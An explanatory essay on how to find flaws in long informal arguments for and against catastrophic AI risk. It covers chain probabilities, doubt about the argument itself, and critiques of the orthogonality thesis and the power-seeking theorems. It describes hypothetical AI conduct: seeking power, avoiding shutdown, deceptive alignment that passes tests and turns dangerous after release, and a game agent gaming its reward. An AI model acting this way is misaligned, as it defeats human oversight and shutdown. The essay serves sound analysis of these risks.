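# Finding hidden errors in long informal arguments about advanced AI risk

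## What a long informal argument is and how it can fail

Some researchers believe that AI systems more capable than people could one day cause an existential catastrophe, meaning human extinction or the permanent loss of most of humanity's prospects. Others think the chance is very small. Both camps argue mostly in essays, papers and books that move through a series of claims to a conclusion. A recent example is "The Adolescence of Technology", an essay by Dario Amodei, the head of the AI company Anthropic. Kahn (2026), in *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei’s 20,000-word essay on how AI ‘will test’ humanity*, recommended the essay more for its remedies than for its warnings.

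A long informal argument is a chain of claims in ordinary language, offered in support of a conclusion without a formal proof. The claims it starts from are its premises. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Informal Logic*, a complex real-life argument may have tens or even hundreds of premises, usually in layers, where the starting claims support intermediate conclusions that then serve as premises for further conclusions.

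In a formal proof, unlike a long informal argument, every step follows from earlier ones by a fixed rule, so a reader or a computer program can check the steps without weighing evidence about the world. A statistical estimate rests on counting. An insurer can estimate how often houses burn down by looking at a great many houses, and can say roughly how far off the estimate may be. A single piece of evidence is one observation. Bales, D’Alessandro and Kirk-Giannini (2024), in *Artificial Intelligence*, describe a program that played a boat-racing video game. Its designers rewarded it for points, and it steered in circles collecting points instead of winning the race. The argument is the series of further claims needed to get from this fact about one program to a claim about future AI systems.

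A long informal argument can include proofs, estimates and observations. For instance, some researchers have tried to prove mathematically that certain behaviours help with a wide variety of goals. But such a proof cannot show whether the theorem applies to the systems that companies will build, so people argue about that in words.

### Why the AI risk debate takes this form

Existing AI systems have done serious harm (self-driving cars have killed pedestrians), but none has done harm on the scale of a global catastrophe, so there are no past cases to count.

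The central concepts are also in dispute. The philosopher Nick Bostrom treats intelligence as skill at finding the means to a goal, which would allow a very intelligent system to have almost any goal. The philosophers Vincent Müller and Michael Cannon reply that a system would threaten humanity only if it had a richer kind of intelligence that includes the ability to reflect on its own goals, and that such a system might not keep the goal it started with. We cannot settle by measurement which notion of intelligence is right for the question.

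Feedback on these arguments is also slow. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith, who divides his case for concern into six premises, put the chance of an AI catastrophe by 2070 at more than 10%. A weather forecaster can check a forecast the next day, but checking Carlsmith's estimate could take decades, and one outcome would provide little evidence about whether 10% was the right number. AI Impacts, a research group that studies the future of AI, knows of no group of experts with demonstrated skill at forecasting speculative events more than five years ahead. Bales and colleagues advise readers to take the arguments for catastrophic risk as aiming at "plausibility rather than very high probability or proof". The same standard seems right for the arguments against catastrophic risk.

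### Validity, soundness and inductive strength

An argument is valid if its conclusion must be true whenever its premises are true. A valid argument can still have false premises and a false conclusion. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Validity and Soundness* gives this example: every toaster is made of gold; anything made of gold is a time machine; so every toaster is a time machine. Both premises are false, but if they were true, the conclusion would have to be true as well.

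A sound argument is valid and has true premises, so its conclusion is true. For example, all whales are mammals and all mammals breathe air, so all whales breathe air.

Arguments about the future are rarely valid, so inductive strength is a fairer test of them. An argument is inductively strong if true premises would make its conclusion likely but not guarantee it. For example, a poll of several thousand randomly chosen voters supports a claim about the whole electorate better than a poll of fifty people at a rally would. Strength comes in degrees, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes, whereas validity does not.

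A writer can turn an inductive argument into a valid one by moving the doubt into the premises. The philosopher David Chalmers did this when he argued that AI far beyond the human level is coming. His first premise is that there will be human-level AI. His second is that if there is human-level AI, AI that surpasses most people will follow soon after. His third is that if there is AI that surpasses most people, AI far beyond the human level will follow soon after. He concludes that there will be AI far beyond the human level. He qualifies each premise and the conclusion with "absent defeaters", meaning unless something such as a disaster or a decision to stop gets in the way. The form is valid, so a critic has to attack a premise. For example, a critic could doubt the third because each further gain in intelligence may bring a smaller gain in the ability to design better systems.

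### A toy argument and six ways it can fail

The following argument is a toy, much shorter and cruder than anything a careful author would publish.

1. Companies will build AI systems that make plans, because such systems are useful.
2. A system that makes plans has goals.
3. A system that has goals will seek power, because power helps with almost any goal.
4. AI systems that seek power will get it, because they will be more capable than people.
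5. So people will lose control of the future.

Similar arguments appear in serious work. AI Impacts lists one as "competent non-aligned agents". *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case* (Grace, 2022) defends something close to the first two steps before criticising them. It argues that goal-directed behaviour is likely to be worth money and may also arise unintentionally in training.

Step 4 depends on the premise that the more capable party ends up with the power, which is false as a general rule. AI Impacts, discussing a related argument, points out that elephants are much more intelligent than beetles, yet it is not clear that elephants have dominated beetles. If one premise in the chain is false, the argument does not support its conclusion, even if every other step is perfect. The author can switch to a narrower premise, such as that skill at strategy, persuasion and weapons design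 brings power. That may well be true, but it needs its own defence.

The argument has a hidden premise between steps 4 and 5, a claim it needs but does not state. If AI systems gain enormous power but use it only as people direct, people have not lost control. Step 5 therefore also requires the claim that the systems' goals will conflict with what people want. The version on AI Impacts' list includes this as an explicit premise: humans won't work out how to give AI systems goals compatible with human welfare. *The Problem of Missing Premises*, a chapter on argument analysis, separates such premises, which fill a gap in an inference, from the many other unstated assumptions an argument relies on. For example, the toy argument assumes that the world will still have electricity, but stating that would not fill the gap before step 5.

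Readers may fill the same gap in different ways. Richard Whately, in *Elements of Logic*, a textbook from the 1820s, imagines a speaker who dwells on the country's distress and concludes that the government is tyrannical. One listener might supply the false premise that every distressed country is under a tyranny. Another might supply the premise that every country under a tyranny is distressed, which can be true without proving anything about this government. The speaker persuades both, the first through a false premise and the second through a bad inference. So the six kinds of failure overlap, and the label for a fault can depend on how one repairs it. The usual advice is to be charitable and add the weakest premise that makes the step work.

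An author who notices the gap before step 5 may try to fill it with what Bostrom calls the orthogonality thesis, the claim that any level of intelligence can be combined with almost any final goal. The thesis implies only that a powerful system might have goals that conflict with ours. Step 5 says that people *will* lose control, which requires the conflict to be probable. The AI researcher Ben Goertzel has pointed out that safety depends on the goals future systems actually develop, and that human intentions and training methods will probably constrain these. Critics of the risk argument can also go wrong about which goals are likely. Bales and colleagues observe that the philosopher Dmitri Gallow, who doubts that some kinds of power-seeking serve most goals, reaches his negative results by assuming that an AI system's desires are drawn at random from all possible desires. Real systems won't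 get their desires that way.

Steps 2 and 3 both use the word "goal", which creates a risk of equivocation, the use of one word in two senses so that a step only appears to follow. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Fallacies* gives an example: death is the end of life, and the end of life is happiness, so death is happiness. "End" means finish in the first premise and purpose in the second. A route planner has a goal in a thin sense, since it takes a destination, finds a way there and stops. That is enough for step 2, but step 3 needs a lasting aim, one that a system pursues from one situation to the next and that extra power would serve. If "goal" has the thin sense throughout, step 3 is doubtful, and if it means a lasting aim, step 2 is doubtful. *Cruxes in Katja Grace’s Counterarguments*, a reply to Grace from someone who finds the risk argument persuasive, discusses the complaint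 that there are several different concepts of being "goal-directed". Whately explains that the ambiguity looks silly when a logic book prints the two premises side by side, but in real discourse they are often far apart, so an inattentive audience misses the change.

Step 3 also doesn't show how strongly a system would seek power. A system with the goal of proving theorems could use money to hire research assistants or pay for computers, so it has some reason to acquire money. It does not follow that this reason outweighs all others, or that it extends to seizing every computer on Earth. Someone who starts with some pressure towards power and concludes that the pressure is overwhelming has exaggerated its strength. In Whately's example of this error, someone argues that knowing guilty people creates a presumption of guilt, that this man knows some, and that we may therefore presume him guilty.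 The argument slides from a "presumption", which is a slight suspicion, to "presume", which means to believe outright. This error differs from mistaking possibility for likelihood, because it may be certain that a system will want more resources and still be unclear how much more it will want and what it would sacrifice to get them.

Step 4 also covers only two outcomes: people keep power, or power-seeking machines take it from them. The Port-Royal Logic, a French textbook of 1662, calls the mistake of overlooking an alternative imperfect enumeration. Perhaps people will keep track of which AI systems deserve trust and make the systems compete for their business, much as they do with companies, which are also more competent than any one person. Or perhaps people will willingly hand over power because the systems do useful work, as an army might give AI control of its drones. People could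 then lose control of the future even though no AI system sought power. Finding a missing alternative can therefore make the conclusion more or less probable.

### Why the errors stay hidden

These faults are fairly easy to see in a five-line argument. A hidden error is one that the author and most readers have missed. Even an honest author can make one in a short argument. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy illustrates soundness with an argument that is unsound: every tiger is a mammal; no mammal has scales; so no tiger has scales. The second premise is false, because pangolins are mammals and have scales.

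Whately thought that length makes the problem worse, writing that "a very long discussion is one of the most effectual veils of Fallacy". One faulty step is enough to break a chain of reasoning, and the sound steps around it make it harder to spot. He had read a long argument that the potato is not a cheap food. It contained an elaborate and perhaps correct calculation of the yield per acre of potatoes and wheat, the loss in bran and the expense of grinding, but the author slipped in the assumption that potatoes have only a tenth of the nourishment of the same quantity of bread. A review with a reputation for scepticism accepted the whole argument. Whately offered only an anecdote, but the mechanism is plausible, because a reader who has checked nine careful steps has some reason to relax at the tenth.

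Participants in the AI debate make the same charge against one another. Amodei's essay refers to "hidden assumptions" in the theoretical argument for risk, in a passage quoted by a commenter on *On the Adolescence of Technology*.

### A bad argument can have a true conclusion

An unsound argument can have a true conclusion, so finding the flaw is not enough to reject the conclusion. The argument about mammals is unsound, but it is still true that no tiger has scales. Whately held that a refuted argument "ought to go for nothing", but saw that people treat the refutation as proof that the conclusion is false. He also described the converse mistake, in which people who are already sure of a conclusion accept almost any premise that seems to lead to it.

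If the toy argument fails at step 5, it gives no reason to expect that people will either lose or keep control of the future. Other arguments may still support the conclusion that they will lose it. AI Impacts lists ten arguments for existential risk from AI, but warns that they often don't rest on independent evidence, so a flaw in one may well turn up in another.

### The same faults in arguments for low risk

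One argument for low risk goes like this. A catastrophe would be bad for business, so companies that want profits will invest in safety. Their AI systems will therefore be safe, and AI will not cause a catastrophe.

Bales and colleagues call suggestions of this kind reasonable in principle but point out a hidden premise, that developers can foresee dangerous behaviour before they release a system. If developers can't, their good intentions may not be enough. Their motive to spend something on safety may also be too weak to hold a company back when a rival is about to launch. Defenders sometimes add that we *can* design systems that won't cause large-scale harm, but the conclusion requires that companies are likely to do so.

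"Safe" is open to equivocation because it may mean that a system passed the company's tests or that it will do no great harm in the world. A system could pass the tests and still do great harm if it appears safe during development and becomes dangerous after release, which researchers call deceptive alignment. The overlooked alternative is a catastrophe caused by a government or an army, which has no customers to lose. Someone might also introduce a false premise by supporting the argument with a general rule that companies avoid products that cause mass harm. A commenter on AI Impacts' list gives the counterexample of leaded petrol, which companies sold while ignoring the signs that it was dangerous.

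## How small doubts add up along a chain of steps

A careful reader can search a long argument for all six kinds of failure, find none, and still be slightly unsure about every step. Probability theory puts limits on how uncertain these small doubts can make the conclusion.

### Multiplying along a chain

To find the probability that several claims are all true, start with the probability of the first. Multiply it by the probability of the second on the assumption that the first is true, then by the probability of the third on the assumption that the first two are true, and so on. This is the chain rule. For three claims it reads

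P(A and B and C) = P(A) × P(B|A) × P(C|A and B)

where the bar means "given that". P(B|A) is a conditional probability, the probability of B on the assumption that A is true.

David Chalmers's argument from human-level AI to AI far beyond the human level is a chain of steps. Suppose someone puts the chance of human-level AI at 90%, the chance that AI more intelligent than any human will follow it at 80%, and the chance that AI far beyond the human level will follow that at 70%. By the chain rule, the chance of all three is 0.9 × 0.8 × 0.7, or about 50%. This calculation doesn't assume that the stages are independent, because the second and third figures are the chances of those stages if the earlier ones have happened. But it is hard to estimate a later stage as if the earlier ones really had happened. In a world that already has AI more intelligent than any human, research has gone well,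 so someone who estimates the third figure with today's world in mind will probably set it too low. Critics call one version of this mistake the multiple-stage fallacy.

Chains that end in catastrophe are often longer. Sienicki and Sienicki (2026), in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, describe a seven-stage route from a hazardous use of AI, through large-scale spread and failed intervention, to failed recovery and an existential outcome. They give no numbers for it and warn that evidence for one step does not automatically support the whole route. If each of the six transitions had a conditional probability of 80%, the chance of getting from the first stage to the last would be 26%.

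One badly wrong probability can make the whole product badly wrong. GiveWell's *Sequence thinking vs. cluster thinking* (2014), an essay from an organisation that evaluates charities, uses the economist Robin Hanson's case for cryonics as its example. Cryonics means freezing a body after death in the hope of reviving it later. Hanson listed ten conditions and gave each a probability between 50% and 80%, so the product is between 0.1% and 11%. If the correct probability for one of them were 1 in 100,000, the correct product would be at least 50,000 times smaller. An equally unlikely eleventh condition that Hanson hadn't thought of would also make the correct product far smaller.

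### Adding up the doubts

Often nobody can supply good conditional probabilities. The philosopher Ernest Adams showed the importance of a rule that works without them. In a valid argument, the probability that the conclusion is false cannot exceed the sum of the probabilities that each premise is false. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Logic and Probability* (2013) credits Patrick Suppes with the first proof, in 1966.

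Edgington (1995), in *The Logic of Uncertainty*, sketches why the rule holds. A conclusion can't be less probable than a single premise that guarantees it. For example, "it has four sides" can't be less probable than "it's square". We can turn several premises into one by joining them with "and". The joint premise is false only if at least one of its parts is false, and the chance of that is at most the sum of each part's chance of being false. Edgington illustrates this with two broken matches, 0.9 and 0.8 long, lying lengthwise in a matchbox of length 1. They must overlap by at least 0.7, just as two claims with probabilities of 90% and 80% must have at least a 70% probability of both being true.

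Suppose a valid argument has ten premises, each 95% likely to be true. Each has a 5% chance of being false, and these chances add up to 50%, so the premises guarantee only that the conclusion is at least 50% likely. In the worst case, no two premises are ever false at once, and the chance that all ten are true is 50%. If the premises are independent, so that learning whether some are true doesn't change the probability of the others, the chance that all ten are true is 0.95^10, or about 60%. If they are either all true or all false, it is 95%.

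If an argument has twenty premises, each 95% probable, the doubts add up to 100%, so the premises no longer guarantee the conclusion any probability above zero. Adams and Levine point out in *On the Uncertainties Transmitted from Premises to Conclusions in Deductive Inferences* that this worst case, in which the doubts add up in full, is always logically possible when the argument depends on every premise. A lottery with a million tickets is an extreme example. "Ticket 1 won't win" is almost certain, and so is the same claim about each other ticket, but together these claims imply that no ticket will win, which is false.

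These figures are lower bounds on the probability of the conclusion, because the conclusion may be true even if a premise is false. Suppose the ten premises have a 60% chance of all being true, and the conclusion has a 30% chance of being true if at least one is false. The probability of the conclusion is then 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.3, or 72%. Someone who multiplies the premises' probabilities and reports 60% as the probability of the conclusion has assumed, usually without noticing, that the conclusion is false whenever a premise is false.

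The floor also disappears if the argument is not valid. In Edgington's example, someone who thinks it 90% likely that Mary will get a higher mark than John in a test, and 80% likely that John will get a higher mark than Sue, must think it at least 70% likely that Mary will get a higher mark than Sue. But if the same probabilities are about tennis matches, nothing follows about whether Mary will beat Sue, since Mary could beat John, John could beat Sue and Sue could beat Mary. Similarly, if an argument about AI is missing a premise, a reader could be 99% sure of every stated premise and still have no reason to accept the conclusion.

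The same arithmetic applies to safety arguments. *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (2025) works through part of a safety case, which is a structured argument that a system is safe enough to use. This part claims that if AI makes a new type of cyber attack possible, the developer will detect it and take the system offline within seven days. That requires monitoring that catches the attack within a day, a revision of the safety case within five days, and a shutdown within one more. The paper assumes probabilities of 60%, 90% and 80% for these three steps, and adds four linking premises. Multiplying all seven probabilities gives the claim a probability of about 20%, while adding up the doubts gives a guaranteed minimum of zero. To reach 95% by either method, each of the seven inputs would need a probability of about 99.3%, and this claim is only one part of a much larger safety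 case.

The paper makes a small error in deriving the sum when it states that independent doubts add up exactly. Doubts add up exactly only if no two of them can be right at once. Two independent doubts of 10% combine to 19% rather than 20%, because both are right in 1% of cases and the sum counts those cases twice.

It also notes that a more thorough safety case tends to get a lower score, because each new claim adds some doubt. A careless case may involve just as much doubt without stating it.

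### Spare premises and separate arguments

Doubt builds up more slowly when an argument's conclusion doesn't need every premise to be true. In an example that Adams and Levine analyse, the conclusion is that at least two of three premises are true, and each premise has a 10% chance of being false. The conclusion then has at most a 15% chance of being false, or 2.8% if the premises are independent.

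They also imagine a telephone survey of 1,000 people, of whom 629 report that they are Democrats. Suppose each report has a 1% chance of being false. Deducing that exactly 629 are Democrats depends on all 1,000 reports, and their doubts add up to far more than 100%. The claim that at least 600 are Democrats fails only if 30 or more of the 629 reports are wrong. On average about six will be, so the chance of 30 or more is at most 21%, however the errors are related. If the errors are independent, it is less than one in a billion. The author of a long argument can similarly aim for a weaker conclusion that survives a few mistakes.

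The most favourable case is when several arguments would each be enough alone to establish the same conclusion. Suppose there are three, each with a 50% chance of being sound. If they are independent, the chance that all three fail is 12.5%, so the conclusion has a probability of at least 87.5%.

A shared assumption can greatly reduce the chance that at least one of several arguments is sound. Suppose three arguments, each 50% likely to be sound, all rely on one claim that is 60% likely, such as that future AI systems will have lasting aims. The rest of each argument must then be 83% likely given that claim. The chance that at least one argument is sound falls to just under 60%, and adding more arguments that rely on the same claim cannot raise it above 60%.

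In a chain, by contrast, shared assumptions can raise the chance that every step holds. Suppose again that there are ten premises at 95%, but that they all rely on one background claim at 96% and are otherwise independent. The chance that all ten are true rises from 60% to about 86%, because most of the doubt about each premise is now doubt about the same background claim. Something similar may hold for the safety case, where monitoring, revision and shutdown could share a team and a budget. If the team is good, all three are likely to go well, so multiplying their separate probabilities makes the claim look less likely than it is.

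Arguments that AI risk is low often need several claims to all be true, even when it looks as if any one would be enough. Suppose there are ten routes to an AI catastrophe, and someone shows that each is 95% likely to be blocked. Safety requires that all ten be blocked. If the routes are independent, the chance of this is about 60%, which leaves a 40% risk. Sienicki and Sienicki make the general point that blocking one route reduces the risk from that route, but a claim about overall risk must also consider the other routes and any weaknesses they share. Someone who lists ten routes to catastrophe must also show that each really has a 5% chance, and the risks would not add up in this way if the routes were variations on one story.

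GiveWell prefers to weigh several perspectives against each other and to limit the influence of any very uncertain one, however large its estimate. It defends this as a way to make better decisions, without claiming that it leads to more accurate beliefs. The method helps only to the extent that the perspectives can be wrong independently of each other.

### When the whole argument may be flawed

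So far the doubts have concerned particular premises. But an author may have made a mistake that nobody has located, and the number at the end of the argument doesn't include that possibility. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, treat the author's number as a conditional probability. Let X be the catastrophe and let A be the claim that the argument is sound. They use "sound" a little more loosely than logicians do, to mean that the theory and the model are good enough for the purpose and the calculations are correct. A safety report that puts the risk at one in a billion has estimated only P(X|A). The probability we want is

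P(X) = P(X|A)P(A) + P(X|not A)P(not A)

The second half of the formula covers the case where the argument is flawed. Suppose the chance of a flaw is one in a thousand, and the chance of catastrophe if there is one is also one in a thousand. The total risk is then just over one in a million, a thousand times the report's figure, and almost all of it comes from the possibility that the argument is flawed.

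Ord and colleagues estimate how often scientific arguments fail by starting from retractions, the formal withdrawals of published papers. In a large biomedical database, about 6 papers in 100,000 had been retracted. A statistical model suggested that the rate would be between 0.1% and 1% if every journal received as much scrutiny as the top ones. Journals retract papers only for serious and noticeable faults, so this is a lower bound on the rate of serious flaws. But the estimate comes mostly from biomedicine, and they expect the rate to differ between fields. No comparable figure exists for long informal arguments, which nobody retracts, but it would be surprising if they failed less often than peer-reviewed science.

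Their main case is the Large Hadron Collider (LHC), a particle accelerator near Geneva. Before it started, some people feared it might create a black hole that would destroy the Earth. Physicists had answered similar fears about an older American accelerator. One analysis used about 30 steps to estimate that the risk of a different disaster at the older accelerator was less than two in a billion per year. If each step had a one in 10,000 chance of containing an error, the chance of an error somewhere in the analysis would be about 0.3%, more than a million times the stated risk.

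The older accelerator also ran for five years while its safety argument had a gap. The argument was partly that cosmic rays have always caused similar collisions in space, and the Earth and the stars are still here. Max Tegmark and Nick Bostrom noticed that people can only observe a planet that has survived, so the Earth's survival is weaker evidence of safety than it seems. Their corrected estimate of the risk was still less than one in a trillion per year.

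The safety analysis for the LHC was better because it had three layers. Physics suggests that small black holes would evaporate. Any that didn't would be dangerous only if they shed their electric charge quickly, which physics suggests they couldn't do. If both claims were wrong, black holes able to swallow the Earth quickly would also have destroyed dense stars that astronomers can still see. Each layer covers some of the cases where the previous one fails. *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017) reports that Michelangelo Mangano, who co-wrote the analysis, later spoke of probabilities below 10⁻⁴⁰. That figure must assume that the argument is sound, since no human argument is so reliable.

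Ord and colleagues then asked what would make the LHC worth running. The destruction of the Earth would kill at least the 6.5 billion people then alive. If society would accept 1,000 expected deaths, and the safety argument had only one chance in 10,000 of being flawed, the chance of disaster given a flaw would have to be below 0.15%. They thought it too bold to assume such a low number without a substantial argument. The LHC has since run without disaster, which we would expect whether the risk was one in a million or one in 10⁴⁰.

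### The same formula for high and low estimates of AI risk

Suppose an argument puts the chance of an AI catastrophe at 90%, and a reader thinks there is a 40% chance that the argument is flawed. The reader also needs to estimate the chance of catastrophe if the argument is flawed. If that estimate is 10%, the overall chance of catastrophe is 0.9 × 0.6 + 0.1 × 0.4, which is 58%.

Another argument gives a chance of 0.1%, and the reader trusts it much more, seeing only a 5% chance of a flaw. With the same 10% fallback, the reader's estimate is 0.001 × 0.95 + 0.1 × 0.05, or about 0.6%. This is six times the argument's figure, despite the reader's high confidence in the argument.

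| Fallback | Argument for 90% risk, 40% chance of a flaw | Argument for 0.1% risk, 5% chance of a flaw |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 54% | 0.15% |
| 10% | 58% | 0.6% |
| 50% | 74% | 2.6% |

The low estimate is much more sensitive to the fallback in relative terms. But the formula treats extreme confidence in either direction the same way, so it does not favour people who expect catastrophe. If an argument for 99.9% risk has a 5% chance of a flaw and the fallback is 10%, the risk falls to 95.4%, and the chance of avoiding catastrophe rises from 0.1% to 4.6%.

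The fallback, the probability that the conclusion is true if the argument fails, is the least reliable number in the calculation because it has to average over all the ways the argument could fail. If a case for 90% risk fails because one premise deserved 80% instead of 95%, most of the risk remains, but perhaps very little remains if the central concept makes no sense. The fallback therefore isn't simply what one believed before hearing the argument.

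People usually take the fallback probability from other arguments, similar cases in the past or expert opinion. *Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023), which compares warnings about AI with the engineers' warnings before the loss of the space shuttle *Challenger*, argues that risk management often has to work with imprecise, contested probabilities drawn from experts' qualitative judgement. That seems right, but using expert opinion this way can count the same reasoning twice. If experts say 10% partly because they accept the argument for high risk, then 10% is too high a fallback for the case where that argument is flawed. Similarly, the fallback is too low if it partly rests on the argument for low risk that is being doubted.

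### Scott Alexander's version and the objections to it

The blogger Scott Alexander makes the same point in *Confidence levels inside and outside an argument*. In his main example, a model built from polls gives the incumbent in an election a 999,999,999 in a billion chance of winning. The chance of a programming error, or of a staff member swapping the candidates' names, is far higher than one in a billion. So we should be less confident that the incumbent will win than the model's probability implies, even if we know nothing else about the election.

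Alexander argues that without information an election is 50-50, and it takes strong evidence to move far from there. If the model is broken, we lose that evidence and move back towards 50%. This is his answer to the objection that an error could just as easily have made the number too low. In a lottery with a billion tickets, by contrast, each player starts with a one-in-a-billion chance, and a rigged draw is no more likely to favour Bob than anyone else.

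Alexander also discusses a creationist text that gives odds of 10 to the power of 4,478,296 against a living cell assembling by chance. The calculation may well be correct for proteins that come together completely at random, but the text presents the result as the probability that life arose without God, which ignores the possibility that the random-assembly model doesn't apply. As a rule of thumb, someone who is 99% sure that an argument is sound can let it reduce the probability of a disaster by a factor of about a hundred, but not by a factor of 10²⁰.

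One of several objections from readers was that the fallback for the LHC should be tiny. The theory that predicts small black holes at the LHC also predicts that they evaporate, so if that theory is wrong, there are probably no black holes to worry about and the risk goes down. This is a good objection to a high fallback for the LHC, and it is the kind of argument that Ord and colleagues had asked for, but it doesn't affect the formula.

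Another reader worried that distrusting tiny probabilities in general would make any wild claim seem respectable. Ord and colleagues considered a similar complaint, that nobody can rule out that dropping a pencil will destroy the world. They replied that *not* dropping it seems just as likely to destroy the world, so the two possibilities cancel out. That reply works for choices with no plausible mechanism for disaster, but the two sides disagree about whether AI has one.

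A third reader complained that warnings about overconfidence can push people to abandon extreme estimates they have good evidence for. This reader had studied the Amanda Knox murder case closely, estimated a probability of one in a thousand, and then backed down under social pressure. Alexander doubted that anyone could judge a thousand such cases and be wrong only once, but neither of them had data on that.

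The last objection is a regress. If I am 90% sure of a claim but my method for reaching 90% fails one time in ten, perhaps I should be 81% sure. The same doubt applies to the 81%, which gives 72.9%, and so on toward zero. But this multiplication leaves out the chance that the claim is true even if the method failed. If that chance is 50%, the first round gives 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.5, or 86%, and further rounds could never take it below 50%. Another commenter added that applying the same doubt repeatedly counts it more than once.

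Ord and colleagues applied the test to their own paper. Their method had raised a safety report's risk estimate from one in a billion to one in a million. Even if there is a 90% chance that they are wrong and that we should take safety reports at face value, the estimate would still rise to about one in ten million.

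## Errors found in published arguments about AI risk

Several critics believe they have found specific flaws in published arguments about AI risk. Some used formal reconstruction, writing an argument as numbered premises and checking whether the conclusion follows. Others looked for a counterexample, a case where the same reasoning leads from true premises to a false conclusion. Few of these criticisms ended the dispute, but most exposed a further premise that the argument needs.

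### Two senses of "intelligence"

*Existential risk from AI and orthogonality* (Müller and Cannon, 2021) reduces the standard case for concern to two premises. The first is that superintelligent AI is a realistic prospect and would be out of human control. The second is Bostrom's orthogonality thesis, that any level of intelligence can go with any goals. The conclusion is that superintelligent AI poses an existential risk.

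Müller and Cannon think both premises are true, but only if "intelligence" means something different in each, which would make the argument an equivocation. The premise about superintelligence concerns general intelligence, since Bostrom defines a superintelligence as an intellect that greatly exceeds human performance in virtually all domains of interest. The other premise, the orthogonality thesis, concerns instrumental intelligence, the ability to find good means to a given goal.

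Müller and Cannon tried to repair the argument by using one sense of "intelligence" throughout. General intelligence makes the orthogonality thesis doubtful, because it includes the ability to reflect on goals. A person brought up to count grains of sand could come to see this as pointless and stop. Instrumental intelligence makes the claim about losing control doubtful. Programs already play Go far better than people do, and they are harmless because they deal only with the board. A Go program would become dangerous only if it could step outside the game and realise, for example, that it can't win if someone turns it off. Müller and Cannon ask why a system that can realise this would never realise that some things matter more than winning at Go.

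Häggström (2021), in *AI, orthogonality and the Müller-Cannon instrumental vs general intelligence distinction*, replied that instrumental intelligence is enough for both premises. Suppose a superintelligent system whose goal is to maximise the number of paperclips considers whether to preserve ecosystems instead. The only standard it has for comparing the two goals is the number of paperclips, and by that standard switching is almost always a mistake. Similarly, a Go-playing system could work out that killing everyone would violate the Ten Commandments and give that no weight in deciding what to do.

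Häggström allows that an AI may sometimes have reason to change its goal. For example, a more powerful AI might threaten to destroy every paperclip unless a paperclip-maximizing system changed its goal, and offer 10¹⁷ paperclips if it obeyed. The system would then switch for the sake of paperclips. *An AGI Modifying Its Utility Function in Violation of the Orthogonality Thesis* (2020), which Häggström wrote with James Miller and Roman Yampolskiy, uses cases like this, which depend on the system's environment. They are counterexamples to the strong claim that almost any goal is compatible with almost any level of intelligence in every environment. They don't refute the weak claim that for almost any such pair there is some environment where the two are compatible.

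Häggström admits that his reply is partly circular, because it assumes that a very intelligent system can have a stable final goal such as making paperclips. That assumption would be false if objective moral truths exist, any sufficiently intelligent agent can learn them, and whoever knows them must act on them. He doubts that all three conditions hold but doesn't rule it out. Even then, people might not be safe, since the correct morality might favour replacing them with something happier.

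The charge of equivocation is therefore less damaging than it looked. A defender can use one sense of "intelligence" throughout, but must then add the premise that reflection alone won't make a capable system give up a harmful goal. That premise is still in dispute. *The Evolutionary Origin of Values* (2026) dismisses the paperclip scenario as highly unrealistic, arguing that intelligence evolved to help organisms survive and flourish and so always comes with values. That may be true of animals, but it implies only that an intelligent system will have some values, and these might not be humane.

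Cannon also posted the paper on the forum LessWrong, under the title *Is the argument that AI is an xrisk valid?*, so that readers could look for mistakes. One reader guessed that the authors had in mind a possible world where the premises are true and the conclusion is false. The authors replied that they were claiming only that they had looked for a sound argument for existential risk and failed to build one. They had found the alleged fault by reconstructing the argument formally, and had no counterexample to confirm it.

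### What the power-seeking theorems prove

Bostrom argued that some things, such as resources and survival, would help an agent achieve almost any goal, and that many intelligent agents are therefore likely to pursue them. In *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, Thorstad (2026) points out that this conflates the claim that power would help agents reach their goals with the claim that they will pursue it. The case for catastrophe requires an even stronger claim, that a wide range of agents would pursue power enough to permanently disempower humanity. For example, Thorstad could use more money for many purposes, but he wouldn't rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also values fairness, the law and the welfare of others.

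In 2021, Alexander Turner and colleagues published the best-known attempt to support the argument with mathematics. In their model, an agent moves between a finite number of states and collects a reward in each. One state offers at least as many options as another if, after relabelling, the agent can do everything from the first that it could do from the second. Roughly, they proved that if you shuffle any assignment of rewards to states in every possible way, moving towards more options is best in at least as many of the shuffled versions as moving towards fewer.

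Suppose an agent must choose between shutting down and entering a room with two places where it could stay forever. Rewards of 3, 1 and 0 can be assigned to these three outcomes in six ways. Shutting down is best in two of them, and entering the room is best in the other four. If the room had 99 places and all the rewards were different, shutting down would be best in only 1% of the arrangements.

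The power-seeking theorem of Turner and colleagues is about arrangements of rewards, and it does not establish which arrangement a real system would have. Turner and colleagues conjectured, but did not prove, that the agents it describes would tend to accumulate resources at the expense of others. "Power" in the theorem also has a technical meaning, the ability to achieve one's goals whatever they are, so an agent that wants to save the whales seeks power in this sense too. Thorstad found this gap by writing out the premise that the argument for catastrophe needs and comparing it with the theorem.

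He also offers a counterexample that replaces the single shutdown state with "Dreamland", a large network of harmless states, such as counting sheep, that the agent can never leave. If Dreamland is large enough, the theorem implies that entering it is usually best. If that is a good prediction, there is an easy way to make AI systems harmless. But a clever agent would probably see that the states in Dreamland are all much the same and not count each one as a separate reason to go there. In that case the number of states is a poor guide to what the agent will do, so it doesn't support the argument that the agent will avoid shutdown either.

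In another example, he uses his own values, with helping an old lady across the street at 1 and robbing her at −100. If we swap the numbers, he would rob her. If we add blackmail and murder to the options, three quarters of the possible arrangements favour a crime. This doesn't make him any more likely to commit one, because his upbringing didn't shape his values at random. Training doesn't assign rewards at random either, though it may be less reliable than an upbringing.

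An earlier version, *What power-seeking theorems do not show* (Thorstad, 2024), also covers a model by Tsvi Benson-Tilsen and Nate Soares, in which a superintelligent agent allocates resources among regions of the universe and is willing to drain any region it is indifferent to. Applying this to humanity requires the further assumption that the agent is indifferent to the region where people live, or cares about it too little. The 2024 version also raises what Thorstad calls the wise fool problem, which is that the models assume an agent wise enough to defeat humanity but too foolish to represent the reasons against doing so. He cites Müller and Cannon, who made a similar complaint.

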